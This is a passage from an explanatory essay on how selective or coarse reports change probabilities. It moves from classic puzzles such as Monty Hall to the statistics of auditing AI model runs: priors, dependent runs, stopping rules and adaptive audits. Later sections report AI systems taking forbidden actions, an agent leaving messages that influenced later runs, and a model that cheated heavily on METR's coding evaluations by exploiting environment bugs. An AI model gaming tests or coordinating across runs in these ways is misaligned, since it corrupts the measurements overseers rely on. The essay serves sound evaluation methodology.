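Since q can't exceed 1, the contestant never does worse by switching, whatever the host's preference between the doors. Gill points out that the question in vos Savant's version of the puzzle is what the contestant should do, not what any probability is. A contestant who picks the first door at random and then switches wins with probability 2/3 whatever the host prefers, because switching wins whenever the first pick was wrong. Gill considers this a better reason to switch than the usual textbook calculation, which needs the extra assumption that the host chooses at random.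 He blames real disasters, including the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk, on the habit of filling in unknown probabilities with convenient ones.

The advice to switch still depends on a procedure in which the host always opens another door with a goat behind it. If the host offered a switch only when the contestant had picked the car, every switch would lose.

### When can a listener ignore the procedure?

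Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, compare two ways of using a report. In the "naive" way, a listener lists the possible facts, crosses out those that the sentence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. In the "sophisticated" way, the listener lists each possible fact together with everything the informant might have said about it. The sophisticated way is always correct if the probabilities are right. The naive way gives the same answer only under a condition that statisticians call coarsening at random. A report is "coarse" when it narrows the facts to a set of possibilities without identifying the true one.

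If the informant was equally likely to make the report in every case where it is true, the probability of the report cancels out of Bayes' rule. If the report was more likely in some of those cases than in others, those cases become more probable relative to the rest, even though the sentence is true in all of them.

Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, give an example with a fair die. Someone rolls the die out of your sight and tells you that the result is 1, 2, 3 or 4. The only other possible report is "3, 4, 5 or 6", and a coin decides between the two when the result is 3 or 4. In 6,000 rolls, the person reports "1, 2, 3 or 4" about 3,000 times. About 1,000 of those reports follow a 1, which always leads to that report, and about 500 follow a 3, which leads to it only half the time. Given the report, the probability of a 1 is therefore 1,000/3,000,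 or 1/3, and the probability of a 3 is 500/3,000, or 1/6. If you didn't know how the report was chosen, you would probably give each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition can be guaranteed for all probabilities only if no two possible reports can both be true. If a father must say "two boys", "two girls" or "one of each", his reports meet this requirement because only one of them can be true. The reports "at least one is a boy" and "at least one is a girl" don't meet it, because both are true of a family with one of each.

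Suppose an informant has only two possible reports, uses each at least sometimes, and could find that both are true. Coarsening at random then can't hold for both reports unless both are certain to be true. For example, if the father always mentions a boy when he has one, the naive answer of 1/3 is right for "at least one is a boy". But he then says "at least one is a girl" only when he has two girls, so the probability of two girls is 1, not 1/3. If he sometimes mentions the boy and sometimes the girl when he has one of each, the naive answer is wrong for both statements. If he always mentions the girl in that case, the naive answer is right for "girl" and wrong for "boy".

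Overlapping reports can still satisfy the condition if the informant chooses a question without regard to the facts and then reports the answer, whatever it is. Grünwald and Halpern describe a general procedure of this kind, in which each question divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive answers. For example, a host who doesn't know where the car is might flip a coin to decide whether to open door 2 or door 3, and would sometimes reveal the car. If he opens door 3 and reveals a goat, that result was equally likely whether the car is behind door 1 or door 2. The naive answer of 1/2 is therefore correct for him, though it is wrong for a host who knows where the car is and flips a coin only when both doors hide goats.

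Grünwald and Halpern conclude that coarsening at random "holds rather infrequently". They reach this conclusion by working out mathematically which combinations of facts and reports allow it, not by surveying what people say in practice. For example, if there are three possible reports and exactly two are true in every possible case, it can hold, but only if the informant is equally likely to choose either true report. They acknowledge that some of the combinations that allow it come up often in studies with missing data and in survival analysis, which follows patients over time.

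A listener also can't test the condition by collecting more reports. According to a 1997 theorem that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, any pattern of report frequencies could arise from some set of probabilities that satisfies the condition. Suppose half of all fathers say "at least one is a boy" and half say "at least one is a girl". These frequencies would fit the condition if every family had either two boys or two girls. To rule this out, the listener must know from another source that mixed families exist.

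### What if nobody knows the procedure?

Van Ommen and colleagues propose a cautious answer for listeners who don't know how the informant chooses between reports. They model the situation as a game in which the informant, called the quizmaster, chooses among the true reports to make the facts as hard as possible to predict. The listener states probabilities and receives a penalty, which is larger if they gave the truth a low probability. The recommended probabilities minimize the expected penalty against the worst quizmaster.

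After the report "1, 2, 3 or 4", this method gives 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. These are the same numbers as for the coin-flipping informant, but the listener doesn't have to assume that there was a coin. The 1/6 for a 3 is too low if the informant always says "1, 2, 3 or 4" after a 3, and too high if the informant always says "3, 4, 5 or 6" instead. The method is a compromise between the two. In the Monty Hall problem, it gives 1/3 to the contestant's door and 2/3 to the other closed door.

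For Smith, the same method gives 1/2 if his only other possible statement was "at least one is a girl". A listener who answers 1/2 after either statement has the same expected penalty whatever the value of q, because the listener makes the same prediction about a father with one of each whichever child he mentions. No other answer guarantees a lower expected penalty, because 1/2 is exactly right for a father who flips a coin to decide which child to mention.

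Van Ommen and colleagues admit that real informants rarely try to be as uninformative as possible. They note that a company may want to present its performance in the best light. Their answer is therefore a safeguard rather than a description of what such a company does. It also requires a list of the reports the informant could have made, which the listener may not have. In some games that closely resemble Monty Hall, two standard penalties lead to different probabilities. A listener who finds this too speculative can keep the whole range of probabilities instead. For example, if a father of two boys always says "at least one is a boy", the probability of two boys lies between 1/3 and 1.

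Nathan (1986), in *How Not to Solve It*, objects to treating puzzles like these as paradoxes. Nathan re-examines six of them and argues that turning a problem into mathematics should be kept separate from solving the mathematics. Nathan argues that once the possible outcomes are set out explicitly, each puzzle is either ambiguous, and so has no solution, or straightforward. On this view, Bar-Hillel and Falk went wrong by applying mathematics to questions that were not yet mathematical.

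Bar-Hillel (1989), in *How To Solve Probability Teasers*, replies that this amounts to making sure in advance that a problem has a unique formal solution, and that Nathan says little about how to do so. Real-life problems can seldom be formalised in only one way. An example from Grünwald and Halpern supports Bar-Hillel. Judy Benjamin is lost, and her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in one particular part of it. To treat this message in the sophisticated way, Judy would need to know everything else that headquarters could have said and when it would have said it. She could hardly have listed all this before the radio call.

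Nathan is right that Smith's puzzle has no unique answer until someone specifies the procedure. But "no solution" is too strong, because even an ambiguous statement can narrow the range of possible answers. If fathers of two boys always say "at least one is a boy", the probability of two boys is at least 1/3 for any value of q. The informant can also specify the procedure much more easily than the listener can. Smith knows why he mentioned a boy, just as an auditor knows how a run ended up in a report, but their listeners and readers usually have to guess.

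### How people answer when the wording changes

Bar-Hillel advises learning to recognise common mistakes. *Partition–Edit–Count* (Fox and Levav, 2004) tested one proposed explanation of these mistakes, which is that people divide the possibilities into a few cases that seem interchangeable, strike out those that the new information excludes, and count what is left. This is the naive method, and its answer depends on which cases come to mind at the start.

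Fox and Levav tested the problem of Smith's children on 122 business students at Duke University who were near the end of a course on probability and statistics. Sixty of them read that Mr. Smith says he is the father of two, at least one of them a boy, and gave the probability that "the other child" is a boy. The remaining 62 read that Smith says he has two children and "it is not the case that they are both girls", and gave the probability that both are boys. Fox and Levav expected "the other child" to suggest only two cases, boy and girl, and the second wording to suggest all four kinds of family.

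| Answer | "At least one is a boy" / "the other child" | "Not both girls" / "both children" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 85% | 39% |
| 1/3 | 3.3% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 3.3% | 24% |
| Other | 8.3% | 6.4% |

The new wording made answers of 1/3 more than nine times as common. It also produced many more answers of 1/4, which is the probability of two boys before Smith says anything. Fox and Levav think the students who answered 1/4 considered all four kinds of family but forgot to rule out the one with two girls. Of the students who read the new wording and described how they had divided up the possibilities, 37% listed two boys, one of each and two girls, ignoring birth order. Treating these three cases as equally likely is a mistake that leads to the answer 1/2.

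Fox and Levav count 1/3 as the correct answer to both versions, which is debatable because Smith volunteers the information in both. If he flips a coin in Gardner's way to decide what to say, 1/2 is correct for "at least one is a boy". The two versions may not suggest the same procedure. "It is not the case that they are both girls" is an odd thing to volunteer and sounds more like the answer to a question, which would favour 1/3. But most of the students who answered 1/2 probably hadn't considered how Smith chose what to say. Many explained that each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl whatever the sex of the other, and they would have given that reason under any procedure. The experiment also changed both Smith's statement and the question that followed it, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

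A card experiment avoids the dispute about the right answer because the participants knew the procedure in advance. Fox and Levav recruited 104 visitors to the Duke student center. The experimenter dealt five shuffled cards face down, two to the visitor and three to himself. One of the five was an ace, and the visitor would win a dollar by holding it at the end. The experimenter then said that he would look at his own cards and turn up none, one or two that were not the ace, depending on the group. He could do this whether or not he held the ace, so the probability that he held it stayed at 3/5.

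The median answer was 3/5 when he turned up no cards, 1/2 when he turned up one and 1/3 when he turned up two. The visitors evidently excluded the cards they could see and counted the rest. Trading hands with him would have improved their chances in every group, but the share who agreed to trade fell from 58% to 23% and then to 15%.

In a follow-up with 126 new visitors, the experimenter announced what he was going to do, then always identified two of his cards as not the ace. When he turned them face up, 8% of the visitors gave the correct answer of 3/5 and 66% said 1/3. When he only pointed to them, leaving them face down, 26% were correct and 48% said 1/3. The most common answer in both groups was therefore 1/3, which doesn't take his announcement into account.

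## What does one positive run tell us about the model's other runs?

A model's runs all come from the same weights, so if it takes a forbidden action in run 17, whatever made that likely is probably present in run 18 as well. The sexes of two siblings aren't linked in this way, and when the older child is a boy, the younger is still about equally likely to be a boy or a girl. When the per-try rate p was fixed at 1%, learning that run 17 was positive left the probability for run 18 at 1%. But if the reader doesn't know p, a positive run is evidence that p is high, which makes other positive runs more probable.

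### Exchangeable runs and a prior for the rate

If the order of the runs carries no information for the reader, a log with positives in runs 3 and 17 is as probable as one with positives in runs 41 and 90. Statisticians call such runs exchangeable, though they needn't be independent. According to a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, if the series could go on without limit, the reader's probabilities must be the same as for independent runs with some unknown rate of positives, p. The runs are then dependent only because the reader doesn't know p, and someone who knew it would learn nothing about run 18 from run 17.

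The reader therefore needs a prior for p. A convenient choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r positive runs out of n, we add the number of positive runs to a and the number of negative runs to b, which gives the posterior Beta(a + r, b + n − r). Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* to estimate, for each prompt in a test, the probability that the model's output has a given property.

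### Two runs

For a given p, run 1 is positive with probability p, both runs are positive with probability p^2, and at least one is positive with probability 1 − (1 − p)^2. The reader averages each of these over the prior. Writing E for that average, we get

P(both, given that run 1 had it) = E[p^2] / E[p]

P(both, given that at least one had it) = E[p^2] / (1 − E[(1 − p)^2]).

Under the uniform prior, E[p] is 1/2, and E[p^2] and E[(1 − p)^2] are both 1/3. If we learn that a named run was positive, the probability that both runs were positive is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. If we learn only that at least one run was positive, the probability is (1/3)/(1 − 1/3) = 1/2. For two independent fair coins, as for two children, the corresponding probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3.

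The probabilities are 2/3 and 1/2, as they were for Bertrand's boxes, because under the uniform prior zero, one and two positive runs are equally likely, just as his three boxes are. Treating the three cases as equally likely is therefore correct for two runs under this prior, although it is a mistake for families.

There is a shortcut from one answer to the other. Let m be the probability that a given run is positive, and let x be the probability that both are positive given that run 1 is. Then both are positive with probability mx, and at least one is positive with probability 2m − mx, so

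P(both, given that at least one had it) = x / (2 − x).

This holds for any prior. The existence claim gives a lower probability than the named-run claim unless x is 0 or 1.

### The 100-run log with an unknown rate

Now take the log of 100 runs in which only run 17 was positive. Assume that the auditor chose run 17 before making any runs, and that a reader of "run 17 had it" knows nothing about the other 99. (A run that the auditor picked out because it was positive needs a different calculation.) Under the uniform prior, the mean of p starts at 0.5 and changes as follows:

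- "Run 17 had it" adds one positive run, which gives Beta(2, 1) and a mean of 2/3, or 0.667.
- "At least one of the 100 had it" gives (1/2 − 1/10,302) / (100/101), or 0.505. Before reading the claim, the reader considers every total from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the claim excludes only the total of 0. The term 1/10,302 is E[p(1 − p)^100], the share of the prior mean that comes from logs without a positive run.
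- "Exactly one of the 100 had it" adds one positive and 99 negative runs, which gives Beta(2, 100) and a mean of 2/102, or 0.020.

A uniform prior is a strange starting point for serious misconduct, since it gives a probability of one half that the model misbehaves in most runs. A Beta(1, 99) prior has a mean of 1% and gives a probability of only about 0.6% (0.95^99) to rates above 5%. With this prior, the probability that the model misbehaves in a new run is about 2.0% (2/101) after the named-run claim, about 1.5% (299/20,000) after the existence claim, and 1% (2/200) after the rate claim.

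| What the reader learns | Mean of p, uniform prior | Mean of p, Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.0100 |
| Run 17, fixed in advance, had it | 0.667 | 0.0198 |
| At least one of the 100 had it | 0.505 | 0.0150 |
| Exactly one of the 100 had it | 0.020 | 0.0100 |

The mean of p is also the probability that run 101 will have the property. Under the uniform prior, a reader should therefore put that probability at 67% after being told "run 17 had it", but at 2% after being told "exactly one of the 100". Both sentences are true of the same log, but the first leaves out the 99 negative runs, which would have lowered the estimate. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, "exactly one of the 100" leaves the estimate at 1%, because this reader already expected one in 100.

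An unknown rate also changes what the existence claim implies about the runs in the log. With the rate fixed at 1%, the claim raised the probability for run 17 to 1.6%. Under the Beta(1, 99) prior, it raises that probability to 0.01/(100/199), or 1.99%. Both priors have a mean of 1%, but the probability of at least one positive run in 100 falls from 63.4% to 50.3% when the rate is uncertain, because the prior gives much of its weight to rates so low that 100 runs would probably all be negative. The claim is then less expected, so learning it raises the probability for run 17 further. For run 101, which the claim does not cover, the probability rises only to 1.5%.

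### Do the priors decide the result?

The figure of 0.667 depends heavily on the uniform prior, since "run 17 had it" gives only 0.0198 under the other prior. Even if everyone had the same prior, the three sentences would affect the probabilities differently because their likelihoods differ. For a given p, the likelihood is p for "run 17 had it", 1 − (1 − p)^100 for "at least one had it" and 100p(1 − p)^99 for "exactly one had it".

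| Per-try rate | Run 17 had it | At least one of 100 had it | Exactly one of 100 had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 63.4% | 37.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 99.997% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 50% | almost 100% | almost 0% |

For a reader who is unsure whether the rate is 1% or 10%, the named-run claim multiplies the odds in favour of 10% by ten. The existence claim multiplies them by only about 1.6, because both rates make it likely. The rate claim divides them by about 1,250. These factors are the same whatever odds the reader started with.

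The order of the estimates doesn't depend on the prior either. The ratio of p to 1 − (1 − p)^100 increases with p, so the named-run claim always favours high rates more strongly than the existence claim does. The existence claim favours them more strongly than "exactly one" because the corresponding ratio also increases with p. The three estimates can still be equal, for example if the reader is certain that the rate is either zero or some particular value below 100%.

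The rate claim also brings readers' estimates closest together. A reader with the uniform prior and one with the Beta(1, 99) prior start with estimates that differ by a factor of 50. They still differ by a factor of about 34 after the named-run claim or the existence claim, but only by a factor of two after the rate claim (0.0196 against 0.0100).

Auditors can estimate priors from data instead of guessing them. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses Beta distributions to predict how often language models answer questions correctly, and estimates the distributions' parameters from training questions with ten samples each. An auditor could do the same with earlier tasks or models. The resulting prior would be only as good as the match between those cases and the new one, and a new model may well behave differently from its predecessors.

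### Properties that the weights settle

Some properties, such as the ability to accept images, are present in every run or in none. Let w be the prior probability that the model has such a property. Then p is 1 with probability w and 0 otherwise, so E[p], E[p^2] and 1 − E[(1 − p)^2] all equal w. Both two-run formulas therefore give w/w, or 1. "Run 17 had it" and "at least one of the 100 had it" both imply that all 100 runs had it, and "exactly one of the 100 had it" can't be true.

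Most properties of interest fall between this case and independent tries at a known rate. The table shows several priors, each with a mean of 50%.

| Prior for p | Both positive, given that run 1 is | Both positive, given that at least one is |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 52.4% | 35.5% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 66.7% | 50% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 91.7% | 84.6% |
| Either 0 or 1 | 100% | 100% |

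The sum a + b, called the precision, measures how tightly the prior clusters around its mean. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* notes that when the precision is very high, the calculation reduces to the formula for independent tries at a known rate. When it is very low, almost all the prior's weight is near 0 and 1, so the result of one run almost determines the results of the others, and the two sentences lead to nearly the same probability.

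A fact about the weights can also show up in only a few runs. Suppose a model memorised a password during training and prints it in 1% of its runs. Printing the password is a property of a run, but it can be evidence about a property of the model. If the model couldn't have guessed the password or read it during the test, one run that prints it is enough to show that the model memorised it. Whether the auditor names the run, writes "at least one" or gives the count doesn't affect that conclusion, but it does matter to a reader who wants to know how often the password will leak.

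All three positive sentences rule out a rate of exactly zero, so the wording also doesn't affect the conclusion that the model can show the property. The sentences differ only in how they distribute probability among the other rates.

### How can an auditor tell which case applies?

The auditor can repeat the same task under the same settings. If the grader is reliable, one positive and one negative run show that the property varies between runs of that task. Identical results are harder to interpret. Kher and colleagues note that one output isn't enough to distinguish a rate of 60% from a rate of 99%, since a positive is more likely than not at either rate. Ten outputs are much more informative, because the probability that all ten are positive is 0.6^10, or 0.6%, at the lower rate and 0.99^10, or 90.4%, at the higher. But distinguishing 99% from 100% takes far more outputs, since even 100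 runs at a rate of 99% are all positive with probability 36.6%.

The model also has to generate each repeated answer afresh. A system that stores its first answer and returns it 99 times would produce a perfectly consistent log, whatever the underlying rate. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* checked that its repeated samples were new outputs before estimating any failure rates. Similarly, if the auditor makes the model choose its most probable next word at every step, this removes most of the randomness, and a property that would vary in normal use can look fixed.

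*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of the failure rate settled after about 20–50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping once the estimate is stable. This is sensible for common failures but risky for rare ones. If a model fails on 1% of runs, the probability of seeing no failures in 50 runs is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. In that case, the estimate would be stable at zero from the first run.

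With many tasks, an auditor can run each one just twice and use the number of mixed pairs, those with one positive and one negative run, to find the closest row in the table on priors. Suppose the average rate over 1,000 tasks is 50%. If each task always gives the same result, none of the 1,000 pairs will be mixed. If the tasks' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 333 will be, because 2 × E[p(1 − p)] is 1/3. If every task has a rate of 50%, about 500 will be.

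Real tests produce both patterns. Kher and colleagues gave the older model GPT-4o mini 100 harmful prompts and estimated that it refused most of them more than 95% of the time. They also estimated a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. When a refusal rate is that high or that low, one run is a good guide to the next. Results varied more for an agent that used GPT-5.4 nano to answer 27 questions by searching the web. In a single run where the model always chose the most probable next word, the agent answered 17 correctly, but the most likely number of questions it would get right more than 90% of the time was only 6.

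In a text-based simulation, another agent failed 4 of 15 household tasks in a single run. It solved two of those four in at least 10 of 15 repeated attempts. An auditor who reported "the agent failed task 3" based on the single run would be accurate about that run, but a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent can't do the task.

### Runs on several tasks

A log of 100 runs might contain 100 attempts at one task or ten attempts at each of ten tasks. In the second log, the runs are not all exchangeable, because a run is better evidence about other runs on the same task than about runs on different tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give each task its own rate and assume that runs are independent once the rates are known.

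In one of their examples, an agent has a success rate of 20% on a task that comes up three quarters of the time, and 80% on a task that comes up one quarter of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 35%. If the auditor draws a task at random, two runs on that task both succeed with probability 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 0.19. After one success, a second run on the same task therefore succeeds with probability 0.19/0.35, or 54.3%. For a second run on a newly drawn task, the probability is still 35%, because the reader of this example already knows the mix of tasks and both rates. Given only that "at least one of the two runs succeeded", the probability that both did is x/(2 − x), where x is the probability that the second run succeeds if the first did. This gives 37.3% if the runs were on the same task, and 21.2% if the auditor drew a new task for the second run.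 The reader can't choose between these answers unless the report states which runs share a task.

Mixing up runs and tasks also makes an estimate look too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found an average success rate of 48.25%. As an estimate for the wider population of tasks, this has a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 7.3 percentage points. An auditor who treated the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would calculate a standard error of only 2.5 points. The 400 runs estimate the wider success rate about as precisely as 400 × (2.502/7.329)^2, or 47, runs on different tasks. More runs on the same 20 tasks would improve the estimates for those tasks but would hardly improve the estimate for tasks outside the test.

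### Runs that affect one another

Milletarì and Kundu leave dependent runs to future work, but such runs do occur. In AISI's July incident, the runs were dependent partly because of messages that one agent had left on GitHub, outside the model's weights.

Suppose each run in a clean environment has a 1% chance of being positive, but a positive run leaves behind files that raise the next run's chance to 30%. In 10,000 pairs of runs, run 1 is positive in 100, and run 2 is also positive in 30 of those. Run 2 is positive in another 99 pairs in which run 1 was negative. The probability that both runs are positive is 30/100, or 30%, given that run 1 was positive; 30/129, or 23.3%, given that run 2 was positive; and 30/199, or 15.1%, given that at least one was positive. The order of the runs matters, so they are not exchangeable, and the shortcut x/(2 − x) no longer works. The 30% also doesn't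 measure how the model would behave in a clean environment, where the chance is still 1%.

If the files stay in place for the rest of a 100-run log, the formula for the existence claim still holds, because the files appear only after the first positive run. The probability of no positive run is still 0.99^100. The formulas for the other two claims fail. Run 17 may be positive because of an earlier run, so its probability is higher than 1%. The probability of exactly one positive run falls from 37.0% to about 1.3%, because every run after the first positive one now has a 30% chance of being positive. If the log contains 40 positive runs, they may all stem from a single event, and "40 runs in 100" would greatly overstate the rate in a clean environment.

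Runs can also make one another less likely to be positive. If several agents share one test account and the forbidden action is to delete it, only one of them can succeed. Learning that "Run 17 had it" then lowers the probability for every other run to zero. An unknown rate can't lower it, because a positive run can only raise the estimate of p or leave it unchanged. To avoid both kinds of interference, an auditor can restore the environment before each run and keep the agents from communicating. If that isn't possible, the auditor can check whether positive runs cluster after the first one, which would suggest that the order of the runs carries information.

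## Does it matter how the reported run was found and checked?

"Run 17 had the property" raised the mean of the per-try rate p from 0.5 to 0.667 under a uniform prior, but only if the auditor had chosen run 17 before making any runs. Auditors rarely do that, and usually make the runs, look for positive ones and report one of them. The sentence is still true when they do this, but it is usually weaker evidence of a high rate.

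### How the auditor came to name run 17

Suppose the auditor searches all 100 runs and names one of the positive runs at random. The likelihood of reading "run 17 had it" is the probability that the log has at least one positive run, times the probability that the auditor then names run 17. The second probability is 1/100 for every value of p, because each run is equally likely to be the one named. It therefore cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the mean of p is 0.505, the same as for "at least one of the 100 had it".

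If the auditor reads the log in order and names the first positive run, run 17, the reader also learns that runs 1 to 16 were negative. One positive and 16 negative runs turn the uniform prior into Beta(2, 17), which has a mean of 2/19, or 0.105. If the auditor instead reads backward from the last run and stops at run 17, the other 83 runs read were negative, and the mean falls to 2/86, or 0.023.

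| How the auditor chose run 17 | Likelihood, up to a constant | Mean of p, uniform prior | Mean of p, Beta(1, 99) prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | p | 0.667 | 0.0198 |
| Random positive run after a full search | 1 − (1 − p)^100 | 0.505 | 0.0150 |
| First positive run in order | p(1 − p)^16 | 0.105 | 0.0171 |
| Last positive run in order | p(1 − p)^83 | 0.023 | 0.0109 |

The second and third rows swap places between the two priors. A reader with the uniform prior expected many positive runs, so 16 negative ones in a row are a surprise. A reader with the Beta(1, 99) prior expected about one in 100, so a positive run as early as the 17th is a mild sign of a higher rate. Whether "the first positive run was number 17" is stronger or weaker evidence of a high rate than "at least one run was positive" therefore depends on the prior.

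The selection rule also affects the probabilities for the other runs. With the rate fixed at 1%, naming run 17 in advance leaves the probability for run 18 at 1%. If the auditor instead searches the full log and names a random positive run, the probability for run 18 drops to 0.58%. A log with at least one positive run has an average of 1/0.634, or 1.577, positive runs. Excluding run 17 leaves an average of 0.577 among the other 99 runs, or 0.58% each. The probability falls below 1% because the auditor is more likely to name run 17 when there are no other positive runs to name.

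An organisation can select among whole logs in the same way. Suppose ten teams each make 100 runs of a model with a 1% rate of positive runs, and the organisation publishes the log with the most. The probability that a single log has three or more positive runs is 7.9%. The probability that the worst of ten logs has three or more is 1 − 0.921^10, or 56%, so a published report of "three runs in 100" would be unremarkable for this model.

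### Stopping at the first failure

Many searches stop at the first positive run. If that is run 17, the likelihood of the log is p(1 − p)^16 and the mean of p is again 0.105. The mean would be the same if the auditor had planned 17 runs from the start and only the last had been positive. A reader who uses Bayes' rule can ignore the reason for stopping if the report gives the complete results and the decision to stop depended only on those results.

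Leaving out the number of runs does far more damage. An auditor who keeps going until a run fails can eventually write "at least one run had the property" about any model whose failure rate isn't zero. The sentence then has a likelihood of 1 at every nonzero rate, so it leaves the mean of the uniform prior at 0.5. The reader needs to know how many runs it took to find the failure. A first failure in run 3 gives a mean of 2/5, or 0.4, while a first failure in run 300 gives 2/302, or 0.007.

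The raw proportion is also misleading. If a model's failure rate is 1%, 63% of such searches end before run 100, and each of those gives a proportion above 1%. For a failure rate p, the average proportion over many searches is p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), which is 4.7% when p is 1%. Someone who averaged figures like "one failure in 17 runs" from different audits of such models would get almost five times the true rate.

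Choosing when to stop also undermines the usual significance tests. A p-value is the probability of results at least as bad as those observed if the model were in fact acceptable, and auditors often reject the model when the p-value falls below 5%. This limits the chance of rejecting an acceptable model to 5% only if the auditor fixes the number of runs beforehand and calculates the p-value once. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) that if the auditor recalculates the p-value after every run and can stop at any time, the test is certain to reject an acceptable model eventually.

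### Changing the tests midway

Auditors also use early results to decide what to test next. Suppose 50 runs on randomly selected ordinary tasks contain one failure, on a task that involves deleting files. The auditor then makes 50 more runs on tasks of that kind, and 20 of them fail. "21 runs in 100 failed" is true, but 21% is the failure rate only for this mixture of tasks. If file deletion makes up 2% of ordinary use and the model never fails elsewhere, the rate in ordinary use is about 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%.

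Zhou and colleagues accept that an audit of this kind can't estimate average performance, and instead use it to test two hypotheses about failure modes. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs, above some minimum size, on which the model's average score falls below a threshold. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it shows that the model isn't robust. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will find a failure mode within a set number of cases and then stay in it. If this null is rejected, the model has passed only this particular audit.

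To test the null hypothesis that the model meets an accuracy threshold, the auditor starts with one unit of play money and bets against the model on each case. For example, if the threshold is 90% and the auditor bets that the true figure is 70%, a wrong answer multiplies the money by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and a correct one by 0.7/0.9, or 7/9. If the model gets exactly 90% right, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the model does better, the auditor loses money on average.

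The model's null covers every sufficiently large group of inputs, so if it is true, the auditor can't gain an advantage by switching groups or choosing when to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. Three wrong answers and one correct one give 27 × 7/9 = 21 units, so the auditor can reject the null with at most a 5% risk of a false accusation. The method requires the auditor to draw each case at random from the chosen group rather than pick transcripts by hand.

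In simulations with science questions, an auditor who already knew the weak group needed about 15–25 cases to expose it. Auditors who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that did have a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, because the systems had passed those specific audits, but warn that readers may take them as a sign of robustness. A pass certifies the model as a whole only if the budget is large enough and the auditor's strategy is certain to find any failure mode in the long run. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used up the budget, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed. This restriction does not apply to declaring a failure.

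They also audited a system that used a language model to extract details such as housing and substance use from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The average was above the 83% threshold, but some categories fell below it. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, so the share of errors among its cases is a poor guide to the overall agreement rate. It still correctly concluded that a weak group existed.

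### Dropping runs after the fact

An auditor can also change the evidence after the runs are over by deciding which runs count. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, faced this decision with GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consisted of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

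| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but they can differ widely. Suppose a model cheats in six of ten runs on one long task, succeeds honestly in one and fails honestly in three. Its success rate is 1/10 if cheating counts as failure, 7/10 if it counts as success, and 1/4 if the auditor drops the cheating runs. Dropping them changes the conditioning event, so the auditor is estimating the probability of success given that the model doesn't cheat, rather than the overall probability of success.

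The two probabilities measure different things. The second shows what Sol would do if it couldn't cheat only if the dropped runs would have gone like the others. If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, all six dropped runs might have failed without cheating, and the figure should then be 1/10 instead of 1/4. The log can't settle this because it doesn't show what would have happened without the cheating.

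If a model cheats in every run on a task, dropping those runs leaves no data for calculating its success rate on that task. METR lost several long tasks this way. They would have been especially informative about the model's time horizon, and their absence helps explain why the interval for that time horizon extends to 11,400 hours.

The choice of rule can also change how models rank. According to Transformer, the 11.3-hour estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. An estimate of 270 hours would be far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR's standard rule is sensible for measuring how often users get a legitimate solution, but less suitable for measuring capability, because a model that takes a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task without it. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It based its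 conclusion that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR's post also went through a selection step, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information. It adds that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. A reader who treats the post in Grünwald and Halpern's "sophisticated" way would have to consider other possible posts that OpenAI might not have approved.

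### Showcase examples

Reports often print one or two striking transcripts in full. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a clever arguer who chooses which true facts to mention to persuade a listener that a diamond is in box B. In the discussion of the essay, he explains that the listener's probability should rise with each point and drop sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener then learns that no more points are coming.

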